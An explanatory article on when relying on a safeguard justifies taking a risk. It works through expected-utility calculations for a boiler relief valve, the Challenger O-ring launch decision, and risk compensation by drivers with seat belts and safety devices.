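# When a believed safeguard, or another agent's expected choice, makes a risk worth taking

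## When does a safeguard make a risk worth taking?

A safeguard is any device, person or institution that may prevent or reduce the harm from a risky act, such as a relief valve on a boiler or a colleague who double-checks a calculation. Safeguards can make riskier acts reasonable, as when a trapeze artist tries a harder trick because there is a net below. But the artist is relying on a belief about the net, which could be wrong. An agent (a person, or anything else able to deliberate and act) should therefore be confident enough in a safeguard before relying on it, and how confident depends on what the risky act would gain, how likely the hazard is and how bad the harm would be. Expected utility theory is the standard way to combine these quantities.

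The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The recommendation can change even if the order of preference stays the same. If carrying the umbrella is worth 4, a dry walk without it 8 and a soaking 2, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 4.4, which is higher than the 4 for taking it.

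So the agent has to judge how much worse the bad outcome is, not just rank the outcomes from best to worst. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the choice unchanged, because only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter. Utilities do not have to be sums of money or selfish, so an agent can count a stranger's injury as heavily as its own.

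### A boiler and its relief valve

Suppose an operator can run a boiler above its normal pressure for a day. Doing so gains *b*. With probability *h* the pressure surges, and the surge causes a loss *L* unless a relief valve opens. The operator has not seen the valve, but believes with probability *q* that someone installed one, and that an installed valve opens with probability *s*. Running at normal pressure is worth 0. High pressure can turn out in these ways:

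| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No surge | 1 − *h* | *b* |
| Surge, and a valve opens | *hqs* | *b* |
| Surge, and the valve is missing or stuck | *h*(1 − *qs*) | *b* − *L* |

The operator gains *b* in every row and loses *L* only in the last, so the expected utility (EU) of high pressure is

EU = *b* − *h*(1 − *qs*)*L*

This is greater than 0 when *h*(1 − *qs*)*L* is less than *b*, which rearranges to

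*qs* > 1 − *b*/(*hL*)

The right-hand side is a threshold belief, the probability above which the risky act becomes the better choice.

With *b* = 1, *h* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.95, high pressure is worth 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = +0.5 if the operator is certain that the valve exists. If the operator is 90% confident, *qs* is 0.855 and high pressure is worth 1 − 0.1 × 0.145 × 100 = −0.45. High pressure is worth using only if *qs* exceeds 0.9, so *q* has to exceed 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

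The operator has a 90% chance of facing a gamble worth +0.5 and a 10% chance of facing one worth −9, because without a valve the expected loss is 10 against a gain of 1. The first possibility contributes +0.45 to the expected value and the second contributes −0.9, which gives the total of −0.45. An operator who treats "90% sure" as "sure" therefore makes a bad decision, but will almost certainly see no explosion, since the chance of one on the day is only 1.45%.

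The size of the possible loss moves the threshold a good deal. With the other numbers fixed:

| Loss *L* | *qs* must exceed | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.526 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.842 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.947 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 1 (impossible) |

If the loss is below 10, the operator needs no safeguard. If it is 200 or more, a valve that opens 95% of the time cannot justify the risk, even for an operator who is certain that the valve is there. The operator would need a more reliable valve.

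### Why go by the average?

The operator's day will end in a small gain or a disaster, so it may seem odd to decide by an average of the two. One traditional defence relies on the law of large numbers, by which someone who repeats the same gamble many times will almost certainly average close to its expected value per round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to this argument, and one applies directly to safeguards. The argument works only if the rounds are independent, but a boiler with no valve today will probably have none tomorrow. If an operator starts at *q* = 0.9 and runs at high pressure day after day, rebuilding the boiler after each explosion, the average will settle near +0.5 if the valve exists and near −9 if it does not, rather than near the expected value of −0.45.

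Another defence of maximising expected utility doesn't rely on repetition. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Continuity, the condition most relevant here, implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent should refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the many people who balk at this, and deny that they would ever stake their life for $10, would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car.

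People don't always choose this way. In a well-known problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. One common explanation is that people give more weight to the risk of ending up with nothing when the alternative is a sure thing. If so, a safeguard that people regard as a guarantee may influence them more than the arithmetic warrants.

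### What it is worth to check

Suppose the operator, still at *q* = 0.9, can look behind a panel and see for certain whether there is a valve. With probability 0.9 there is one, and the operator goes ahead with a gamble worth 0.5. With probability 0.1 there is none, and the operator stays at normal pressure for 0. The expected utility of looking first is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. Without the look, the best available choice is normal pressure, worth 0. The look is therefore worth 0.45, and the operator should be willing to pay anything up to that for it. (That the figure mirrors the −0.45 above is an accident of the numbers.)

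The value of the look depends on how confident the operator already is. Below the threshold it is 0.5*q*, because the look lets the operator take a gain they would otherwise pass up. Above the threshold it is 9(1 − *q*), because the operator would have gone ahead anyway and the look only prevents the bad gamble. The value is highest at the threshold, where the two expressions are equal at about 0.47, and falls to 0.09 at *q* = 0.99.

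This example illustrates a general theorem. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the short proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent who looks before deciding can pick the best act for each possible result, so on average it does at least as well as an agent who must pick one act to cover them all. Free information therefore never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it whenever there is some chance that the result would change the agent's choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the theorem back to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and states its conditions more carefully: the evidence must be free and true, and the things the agent might learn must divide up the possibilities without overlap.

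The guarantee holds only in expectation. As Pettigrew stresses, true evidence can still mislead. The operator may look, correctly see a valve, and raise the pressure, and then the valve may stick during a surge. The operator would then have done better not to look. The chance of this sequence is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.45%.

Less reliable checks are worth less. Suppose the light behind the panel is poor, so the operator mistakes some other fitting for a valve with probability *f* when there is no valve. The look is then worth 0.45 − 0.9*f*, which reaches zero when *f* is one half. A record of past success is an even weaker check. A high-pressure day passes without an explosion with probability 0.995 if there is a valve and 0.9 if there is none, so each day without an explosion is only slight evidence for the valve. An operator who starts at 90% confidence needs seven such days to get just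 over the threshold, and somebody has to run the risk on each of them.

The theorem also assumes that checking something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure of it, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to find out. A full test would also destroy some real safeguards, such as a disc designed to burst under pressure, which can burst only once. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false as it stands, and that checking before you act is rational only when it is a way of making your act depend on the answer to a question. This restriction does not affect the operator at the panel, who looks in order to run at high pressure if there is a valve and not otherwise. It would matter for an operator who meant to go ahead whatever the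 panel showed.

### What the formula assumes

The *s* in the formula is the probability that the valve opens given that a surge has occurred. Estimating *s* from ordinary tests assumes that the valve is as reliable during a surge as at other times. Suppose frost causes surges and also freezes valves. The valve might pass 95% of its tests over the year but have only a 50% chance of opening during a surge. High pressure would then be worth 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = −4, even to an operator certain that the valve exists. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition both creates the hazard and disables the safeguard.

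The formula also assumes that the agent bears the whole loss. If half of it falls on the neighbours and the operator ignores that half, high pressure at *q* = 0.9 is worth 1 − 0.725 = +0.275 to the operator. If the neighbours' losses are counted in full, it is still worth −0.45. With these numbers, an operator who counts only their own losses will take the risk whenever they bear less than about 69% of the damage.

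Two further assumptions are that the agent's choice does not change what other people do and that it is not evidence about what they do. Both are needed for *q* to be the same whichever act the operator chooses. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory similarly requires the uncertain facts to be independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, who cannot treat length of life as a fixed unknown because quitting affects it.

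Safeguards that involve people can break this independence in either way. A maintenance crew that hears about high-pressure running might inspect the valve more often, so the operator's choice would change the crew's. Or the operator and the crew might have picked up the same habits from the same training. The operator's willingness to cut a corner would then be some reason to suspect that the crew cut one too, although it would not cause them to. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theorists judge it by what to expect given that one performs it, so they disagree about whether this kind of evidence should count. The cases that follow drop these assumptions one at a time.

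### When the safeguard is another agent

Instead of a valve, the safeguard could be a colleague who may or may not be standing at the gauge, ready to vent the boiler by hand. The arithmetic is the same, with *q* as the operator's confidence that the colleague is there. But the colleague is also making a choice, and may base it on a guess about the operator. Game theory has terms for this situation.

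A best response is the act with the highest expected utility given one's beliefs about what others will do. When the operator is 90% confident in the colleague, the best response is normal pressure, but at 96% it is high pressure, which is worth +0.12.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others'. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, so everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium. Nash (1950) introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. In his terms, one set of strategies "counters" another when each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a set that counters itself. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave an improved proof that every game with finitely many players and options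 has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their options.

A game can have several equilibria, and some may be bad for everyone. In one example in the 1951 paper, two players each receive 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. Both players choosing by coin toss is also an equilibrium, even though each expects −4.5, because neither can do better against an opponent who is tossing a coin.

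Agents can also give best responses to false beliefs, and then they are not in equilibrium. Suppose the operator is 96% sure that the colleague is at the gauge and raises the pressure, while the colleague is just as sure that the operator will keep to normal pressure and goes home. The boiler is now running at high pressure with nobody watching it. Each chose sensibly given what they believed, but either would change course on learning what the other had done.

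One agent's care can make another's more or less worthwhile. The economists Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer drew a similar distinction for competing firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, based on whether more aggressive play by one firm, such as a lower price, makes aggression more or less profitable for its rivals. Precautions are strategic substitutes when more care by others makes my own less worthwhile. If my flatmate tested the smoke alarm this morning, I gain little by testing it again tonight. Precautions are strategic complements when more care by others makes my own more worthwhile. Raising my stretch of a levee does little good while my neighbour's stretch is low, but a great deal once my neighbour has raised it too. An agent who becomes more confident that others are careful will therefore tend to relax about the smoke alarm and take more trouble over the levee.

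## Challenger: launching in the belief that a second seal would hold

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where hot gas had escaped past two rubber seals, one behind the other. The night before the launch, the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had told NASA in writing that if one did not seal, the other would. Thiokol's managers were relying on the backup seal much as the boiler operator relied on a relief valve, but their engineers had warned them that cold weather might weaken both seals at once.

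### The joint and its backup ring

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. At each field joint, where two cases met, a lip on one fitted into a slot in the other. Two rubber O-rings ran around the booster to close the gap between them. At ignition, gas pressure would push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary ring failed to seal, gas would reach the secondary ring and push it into place in the same way.

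In a 1977 test, Thiokol's engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times firing pressure. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint tighter, but the metal parts bent away from each other, opening the gap by up to 0.052 inches. This effect, called joint rotation, mattered most for the secondary ring, which could lose contact with the metal altogether. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that rotation would cause serious trouble and did not redesign the joint.

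NASA rated a part Criticality 1R if its total failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup, and Criticality 1 if it had none. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring no longer worked beyond that point, and on 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1. A Marshall board chaired by Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, approved the change the following month. Shuttle rules required such parts to have a backup, so NASA headquarters had to waive the rule, which it did in March 1983.

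NASA had formally withdrawn its claim that the joint had a dependable backup, but many of the people responsible still believed it had one. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the waiver, told the Commission he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time". Mulloy and two of his Marshall colleagues thought the secondary ring would fail only if the parts of a joint fitted together badly. Some NASA and Thiokol documents tracking damage to the rings still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

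### What was known about the secondary ring

According to a NASA exhibit from the Commission's hearings, the primary ring had sealed in all 171 field joints, although 6 had some erosion of that ring and 2 had soot behind it. So no flight had shown whether a field joint's secondary ring could hold alone. The closest test was in April 1985 at a different joint, where the nozzle meets the booster. The primary ring in that joint, which was at 75°F (24°C), never sealed. The secondary ring held, although hot gas eroded it by 0.032 inches.

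One success in warm weather is very weak evidence, and Thiokol's bench tests that year suggested that cold would matter. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart roughly as far and as fast as the joint opened during ignition, which lasts about 0.6 seconds in a real booster. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

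Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to the company's head of engineering in July 1985 that if what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. He added that failure would mean loss of life.

### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been in January 1985, with the rings at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings of both boosters afterwards, which meant that hot gas had got past the primary rings. In a telephone conference on the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the rings colder than 53°F.

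Their argument was about timing. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves into a gap more slowly. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If gas reached the secondary ring within 170 milliseconds of ignition, the ring had a good chance of sealing. That chance fell over the next 160 milliseconds and was slight afterward, because the joint had opened. Boisjoly feared that a slow primary ring would use up the time in which the secondary ring could still work.

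NASA's managers at Marshall disputed this, with some evidence. A flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind its rings, and rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test fixture rather than a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until, by Boisjoly's account, a senior vice-president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch.

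Joe Kilminster, the vice-president in charge of the booster programme, signed the final assessment and faxed it to NASA. He conceded that the rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest previous flight, that they would take longer to seat, and that more gas might pass the primary ring. But he added, "If the primary seal does not seat, the secondary seal will seat." The Los Angeles Times observed in *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* (1986) that this appeared to conflict with NASA's earlier acknowledgement that it could no longer count on the secondary seal.

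Kilminster reasoned that gas would reach the secondary ring before the metal parts rotated. This had some basis, since even the revised Criticality 1 entry described the joint as fully redundant at the first moment of pressure. But he was assuming that the secondary ring would respond in time despite the cold. It was made of the same rubber as the primary ring and was just as cold, so the doubt about the primary ring applied equally to its backup.

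Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this, because they only had reasons to think failure was more likely. The boiler operator, by contrast, should return to normal pressure as soon as the chance that the valve works drops below the 90% threshold. An operator who waited for proof that the valve would fail would keep the pressure high even if the valve had only a 50% chance of opening.

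### Why two rings can be little better than one

Engineers add backups because two unlikely failures seldom coincide. If each ring fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But cold affected both rings, so their failures were not independent. In general,

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary fails, given that the primary has failed)

and the last term can be much larger than the secondary ring's overall failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one launch in 20 is cold, and that each ring fails once in 1,000 warm launches and once in 5 cold ones. Suppose also that the rings have no other influence on each other. Each ring then fails in about 1.1% of all launches. Multiplying 1.1% by itself suggests a double failure about once in 8,300 launches. The true rate is about once in 500, because nearly every failure happens in the cold,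 when the other ring is also weak. Given that the primary ring has failed, the secondary ring fails 18% of the time.

This is a common-cause failure. Pressure was a common cause as well as cold, since the pressure that the rings had to hold back also pulled the metal away from the secondary ring. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) make the general point in a history of risk analysis for the shuttle: one reliable part can be safer than several unreliable parts in parallel, especially if the parts tend to fail together. (The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding backups can create dangers of its own.)

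In the boiler example, a much milder weakness than the frozen valve's would reverse the decision. Suppose a valve works 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time during a surge. For an operator who knows the valve exists, high pressure is then worth 1 − 0.1 × 0.20 × 100 = −1, rather than the +0.5 calculated from the overall rate. With a surge on one day in ten, the valve would work on 96.7% of quiet days, so an inspector who tested it only on those days would overestimate its reliability during a surge even more.

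### How likely was a failure?

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) examined what NASA could have learned from flight data before the accident. They used the 23 earlier flights with usable data (the boosters from another were lost at sea). They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event varies with another quantity, to relate the number of field-joint rings with heat damage on each flight to the temperature. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F (−1°C), the joint temperature at launch, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

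In the Commission's list of flights, field-joint rings showed signs of hot gas on all four flights with joints below 65°F, but on only 3 of the 19 warmer ones. The argument during the teleconference centred on two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and comparing just those two makes temperature look unimportant. The University of Waterloo has used the episode to teach the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

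A panel of the US National Research Council that included Hoadley had already published a similar calculation in 1988. In *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit broke the failure of one joint at 31°F into four steps:

| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | 0.95 |
| Gas blows past the primary ring, given erosion | 0.292 |
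| Gas erodes the secondary ring, given both of the above | 0.286 |
| The secondary ring fails, given that gas has eroded it | unknown; call it *a* |

Multiplying these gives a failure probability of 0.0792*a* for one joint. The two boosters had six field joints in total, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.0792*a*)⁶. This is about 2% if *a* is 0.05, 11% if *a* is 0.25, and 22% if *a* is 0.5, the value suggested by one reading of Boisjoly's "jump ball". If Kilminster was right that the secondary ring would seat, *a* and the risk were both close to 0.

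The committee meant the calculation only to illustrate a method, and the figures are uncertain. With *a* at 0.25, the 90% interval for the chance of failure ran from 1% to 12%. The figure of 0.286 comes from two cases out of seven, all at 53°F or warmer. The committee found no effect of temperature at that step, but with seven cases it could have detected only a very large one. If cold also slowed the secondary ring, as the bench tests suggested, the warm-weather figures understate the danger.

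If the 1989 estimates are right, launching in the cold added about 11 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so it was worth doing only if a delay would have been more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Early that evening, Thiokol's people had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was worried about a longer delay, since a permanent 53°F limit might have prevented launches until April. But NASA could have postponed one launch without adopting a permanent limit.

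Estimates of the shuttle's overall safety differed even more. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. The record of 24 flights without a disaster could not support a figure that low, since even with a 2% risk per flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss would be about 62%.

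Feynman also objected to the idea that the rings had a safety margin. Kilminster's fax cited a threefold margin because rings had sealed in tests with three times as much material missing as had eroded on the coldest flight. Feynman argued that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and not a measure of how much safety remained.

### Acting on a reliability that nobody knows

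On the night of the teleconference, no one had a well-supported estimate of how reliable a cold secondary ring would be. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle on one probability. An expected utility maximiser averages the possible probabilities, weighting each by how plausible it seems. If the boiler operator thinks that *q*, the probability that a valve exists, could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.99, the operator uses the weighted mean of those values.

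The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Their agent keeps a set of credible probabilities, finds each act's lowest expected utility across the set, and picks the act for which that figure is highest. The rule accounts for a common preference that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on, and no single probability for the unknown urn can justify that preference.

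In the boiler example, with a valve that opens 95% of the time during a surge, high pressure is worth about −0.93 if *q* is 0.85 and +0.41 if *q* is 0.99. A maxmin agent judges high pressure by its worst case, −0.93, and so chooses normal pressure, which is worth 0. An expected utility maximiser also chooses normal pressure if every value in the range seems equally plausible, since the mean is then 0.92 and high pressure is worth −0.26. But if the operator leans towards the optimistic end, with an 80% chance that *q* is 0.99 and a 20% chance that it is 0.85, the mean is 0.962 and high pressure is worth +0.14, so an expected utility maximiser chooses high pressure while a maxmin agent still chooses normal pressure.

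Critics of maxmin object that it can forbid almost anything, because nearly every act could end badly under some probability that an agent can't strictly rule out. If the operator allows that *q* might be 0, high pressure is worth −9 in the worst case, and no amount of favourable but inconclusive evidence will change the recommendation.

Defenders reply that the set should contain only credible probabilities, and that evidence can shrink it. An operator who has grounds for ruling out anything below 0.95 may run at high pressure, which is then worth at least +0.025. Maxmin also allows a cautious agent to look behind the panel first and raise the pressure only if there is a valve. This plan is worth at least 0.425 across the original range, so the maxmin operator should be willing to give up as much as 0.425 to look. This seems a good answer to the charge that the rule forbids everything, but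 the advice still depends heavily on where the agent sets the lower limit. Moving it from 0.85 to 0.95 reversed the advice, and the theory does not specify where it should be.

The choice of rule probably mattered little for *Challenger*. A manager who thought Kilminster three times as likely to be right as Boisjoly would give a one-in-four chance to *a* being 0.5 and a three-in-four chance to its being 0. Averaging would then put the chance of disaster at about 5%, still a large risk to take to avoid a short delay, and maxmin would put it at 22%.

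### Did the managers break the rules or follow them?

The Commission blamed the decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally. In July 1985 Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damaged nozzle rings, then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. The officials who gave final approval to launch knew nothing about the constraint, the waivers or the engineers' objections.

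In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers alike had followed their accepted rules, and that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. Whenever rings came back damaged, they analysed the damage, ran tests, agreed on how much was acceptable and recorded their reasons for flying again. Damage that had once been a departure from the design came to be expected, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The engineers' case against launching, made the night before the launch, was weak by the standards of evidence that both sides accepted. They had few numbers, some of the data contradicted their case, and they had themselves supported flying after earlier rings came back damaged.

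The testimony gives each account some support. Mulloy told the Commission that the dispute was an issue for his own level of management, that Thiokol had resolved it, and that the launch broke no formal criterion. This fits Vaughan's account. But Hardy insisted that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the engineers' original recommendation would have been enough to stop the flight, and Thiokol withdrew it only after NASA, its customer, attacked it. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work, put less weight on poor communication and more on years of poor technical decisions about a joint that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood.

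If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because conscientious people applying the same rules could have made the same mistake. NASA's ratings recorded whether a part had a backup, not how likely the backup was to fail when the part did. The audit committee proposed adding that probability to the shuttle's risk assessments and replacing words such as "unlikely" with numbers. In its worked example, a part with a backup was about 60 times as likely to cause a disaster as a part with none.

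## Drivers with seat belts, better brakes and collision warnings

Drivers may behave differently when they trust a safeguard, unlike the rubber rings in *Challenger*'s joints, which behaved the same way however much anyone trusted them. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the wearer, which gives the wearer a little less reason to avoid crashing. Risk compensation means taking less care, or more risk, because a safeguard has reduced the severity or chance of harm. On the roads it is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that it had wiped out the benefits of American car safety rules.

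### How much less care?

The boiler operator had only two options, but a driver can choose any amount of care, by slowing down, leaving a longer gap or putting away a phone. Let *x* be the amount of care and *c* the cost of each unit of it in time and effort. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance of a crash, which falls as care increases, and *L* the driver's loss in a crash. The driver chooses *x* to minimise

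*p*(*x*)*L* + *cx*

The best level of care is the point at which the burden of a little more care would equal the reduction in expected loss. If a seat belt halves *L*, the loss from a crash, the effect on the best level of care depends on how quickly care reduces the chance of a crash.

One possibility is that *p*(*x*) = *p*₀e⁻ˣ, where *p*₀ is the chance of a crash with no care at all. Each extra 0.69 units of care then halves the chance of a crash, however careful the driver already is. The driver adds care until *p*(*x*)*L* = *c*, so the expected loss equals *c* whatever *L* is. When the belt halves *L*, the chance of a crash doubles and the expected loss is unchanged.

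Alternatively, care might have diminishing returns, with *p*(*x*) = *p*₀/(1 + *x*). The first halving of the chance of a crash takes one unit of care, the next takes two more and the one after that takes four. If the driver chooses the best level of care, the chance of a crash is √(*p*₀*c*/*L*) and the expected loss is √(*p*₀*cL*). Halving *L* now multiplies the chance of a crash by √2, about 1.41, and reduces the expected loss by 29%.

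With *p*₀ = 0.1, *c* = 1 and a belt that reduces *L* from 1,000 to 500, the figures are:

| | Chance of a crash | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀e⁻ˣ, no belt | 0.10% | 1.00 | 4.61 | 5.61 |
| *p*₀e⁻ˣ, belt | 0.20% | 1.00 | 3.91 | 4.91 |
| *p*₀/(1 + *x*), no belt | 1.00% | 10.00 | 9.00 | 19.00 |
| *p*₀/(1 + *x*), belt | 1.41% | 7.07 | 6.07 | 13.14 |

The driver is better off in both cases, and gains more than by driving as before, which would have lowered the totals only to 5.11 and 14.00. Rational choice theory therefore implies some risk compensation but doesn't determine how much, because it doesn't specify the shape of *p*(*x*).

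People can even compensate for a safeguard so much that their expected loss rises. Hoy and Polborn's *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (2014), which covers illness as well as road safety, gives an example in which a better treatment reduces the loss from catching a disease from 10 to 9. People then take fewer precautions, so their chance of falling ill rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and their expected loss from 2 to 2.7. But the burden of taking precautions falls from 5 to 4.05, so they are still better off. The same reasoning applies to drivers, so a rise in crashes, or even in expected loss, does not prove that a device has made its user worse off.

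A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so their expected loss rises in proportion to the number of crashes. It doubles in the first case and grows by 41% in the second. The increase is smaller if the driver cares about pedestrians. Suppose a crash would harm a pedestrian as much as an unbelted driver, and the driver gives both losses equal weight. The belt then reduces the total loss from a crash by only a quarter, and crashes rise by 33% in the first case and 15% in the second.

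### Softening a crash or preventing it

Seat belts and airbags reduce the loss from a crash. Hoy and Polborn prove that improving a device of this kind always leads drivers in their model to take less care. Devices that reduce the chance of a crash can push care either way, depending on whether they make it more or less useful. A rumble strip at the edge of a road alerts a drowsy driver who drifts, so stopping for a rest gains the driver less than it did before. Better brakes may make it more worthwhile to watch the road, because a driver who spots a hazard has a better chance of stopping in time. (These are much like strategic substitutes and complements, with a device in place of another person.)

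Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, expect lane-departure warnings, like rumble strips, to give people the confidence to drive while tired. They are less sure about better brakes, which might make paying attention more worthwhile but might also make high speeds seem safer.

Even when drivers take less care, other road users are better off with a device that prevents crashes than with one that reduces the driver's injuries. Suppose an automatic brake prevents half of all crashes at every level of care. The driver faces the same trade-off as with the seat belt, so care falls by the same amount, but the brake halves the number of crashes that result. In the exponential case, the number of crashes stays the same instead of doubling as it does with the seat belt. With diminishing returns, it falls by 29% instead of rising by 41%.

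Drivers who buy safety equipment have little reason to consider how it affects others. Hoy and Polborn find that they will generally spend too much on equipment that reduces their own losses. Hoy and colleagues see a case for taxing such equipment and for subsidising equipment that prevents crashes, provided its buyers don't become so much less careful that they cause more crashes than before.

### How a safer car could leave every driver worse off

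Drivers endanger each other as well as pedestrians. Hoy and Polborn model a large population of identical drivers, in which each driver's chance of a crash depends partly on their own care and partly on the average care of everyone else. A small improvement in safety technology then changes each driver's welfare by

direct benefit + (value to the driver of others' care × change in others' care)

The direct benefit of a safety improvement is what it would be worth if nobody changed how they drove. A driver's own change in care barely affects their net benefit, because at the best level of care a slight reduction saves about as much effort as it adds in expected loss. The improvement leaves everyone worse off if it makes other drivers less careful and the harm from this exceeds the direct benefit.

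Their numerical example applies the same model to a disease instead of to crashes. A person's chance of falling ill is 0.4 − 0.3*x* − 0.7*X*, where *x* is the person's own care and *X* is the average care of the others. Care costs 5*x*². When the illness costs 10, everyone chooses a care level of 0.3, and the chance of falling ill is 0.1. A better treatment then reduces the cost of the illness to 9. If care stayed the same, this would save each person 0.10. But everyone reduces their care to 0.27, and the chance of falling ill rises to 0.13. The reduction in other people's care costs each person about 0.19, while adjusting their own care gains them less than 0.01. Each person's total cost, including the cost of care, rises from 1.45 to about 1.53.

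These people were taking too little care even before the improvement, because 70% of the benefit of each person's care went to others. If everyone had chosen a care level of 0.4, nobody would have fallen ill, and each person's cost would have been only 0.80. The better treatment moved them further from that outcome.

This result requires fairly special conditions. In the example, illness is already rare, so the direct benefit is small, and the risk of illness depends mostly on how careful other people are. A safer car could do the same harm if crashes met both conditions, but the outcome would also depend on how the chance of a crash falls as people take more care. If it fell exponentially with the same 30:70 mix of own and others' care, halving the loss from a crash would always leave drivers better off as a group, though pedestrians would still face more crashes. A free safety improvement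 could therefore harm every driver in principle, but finding out whether a real one has requires accident data.

### Peltzman, Wilde and complete compensation

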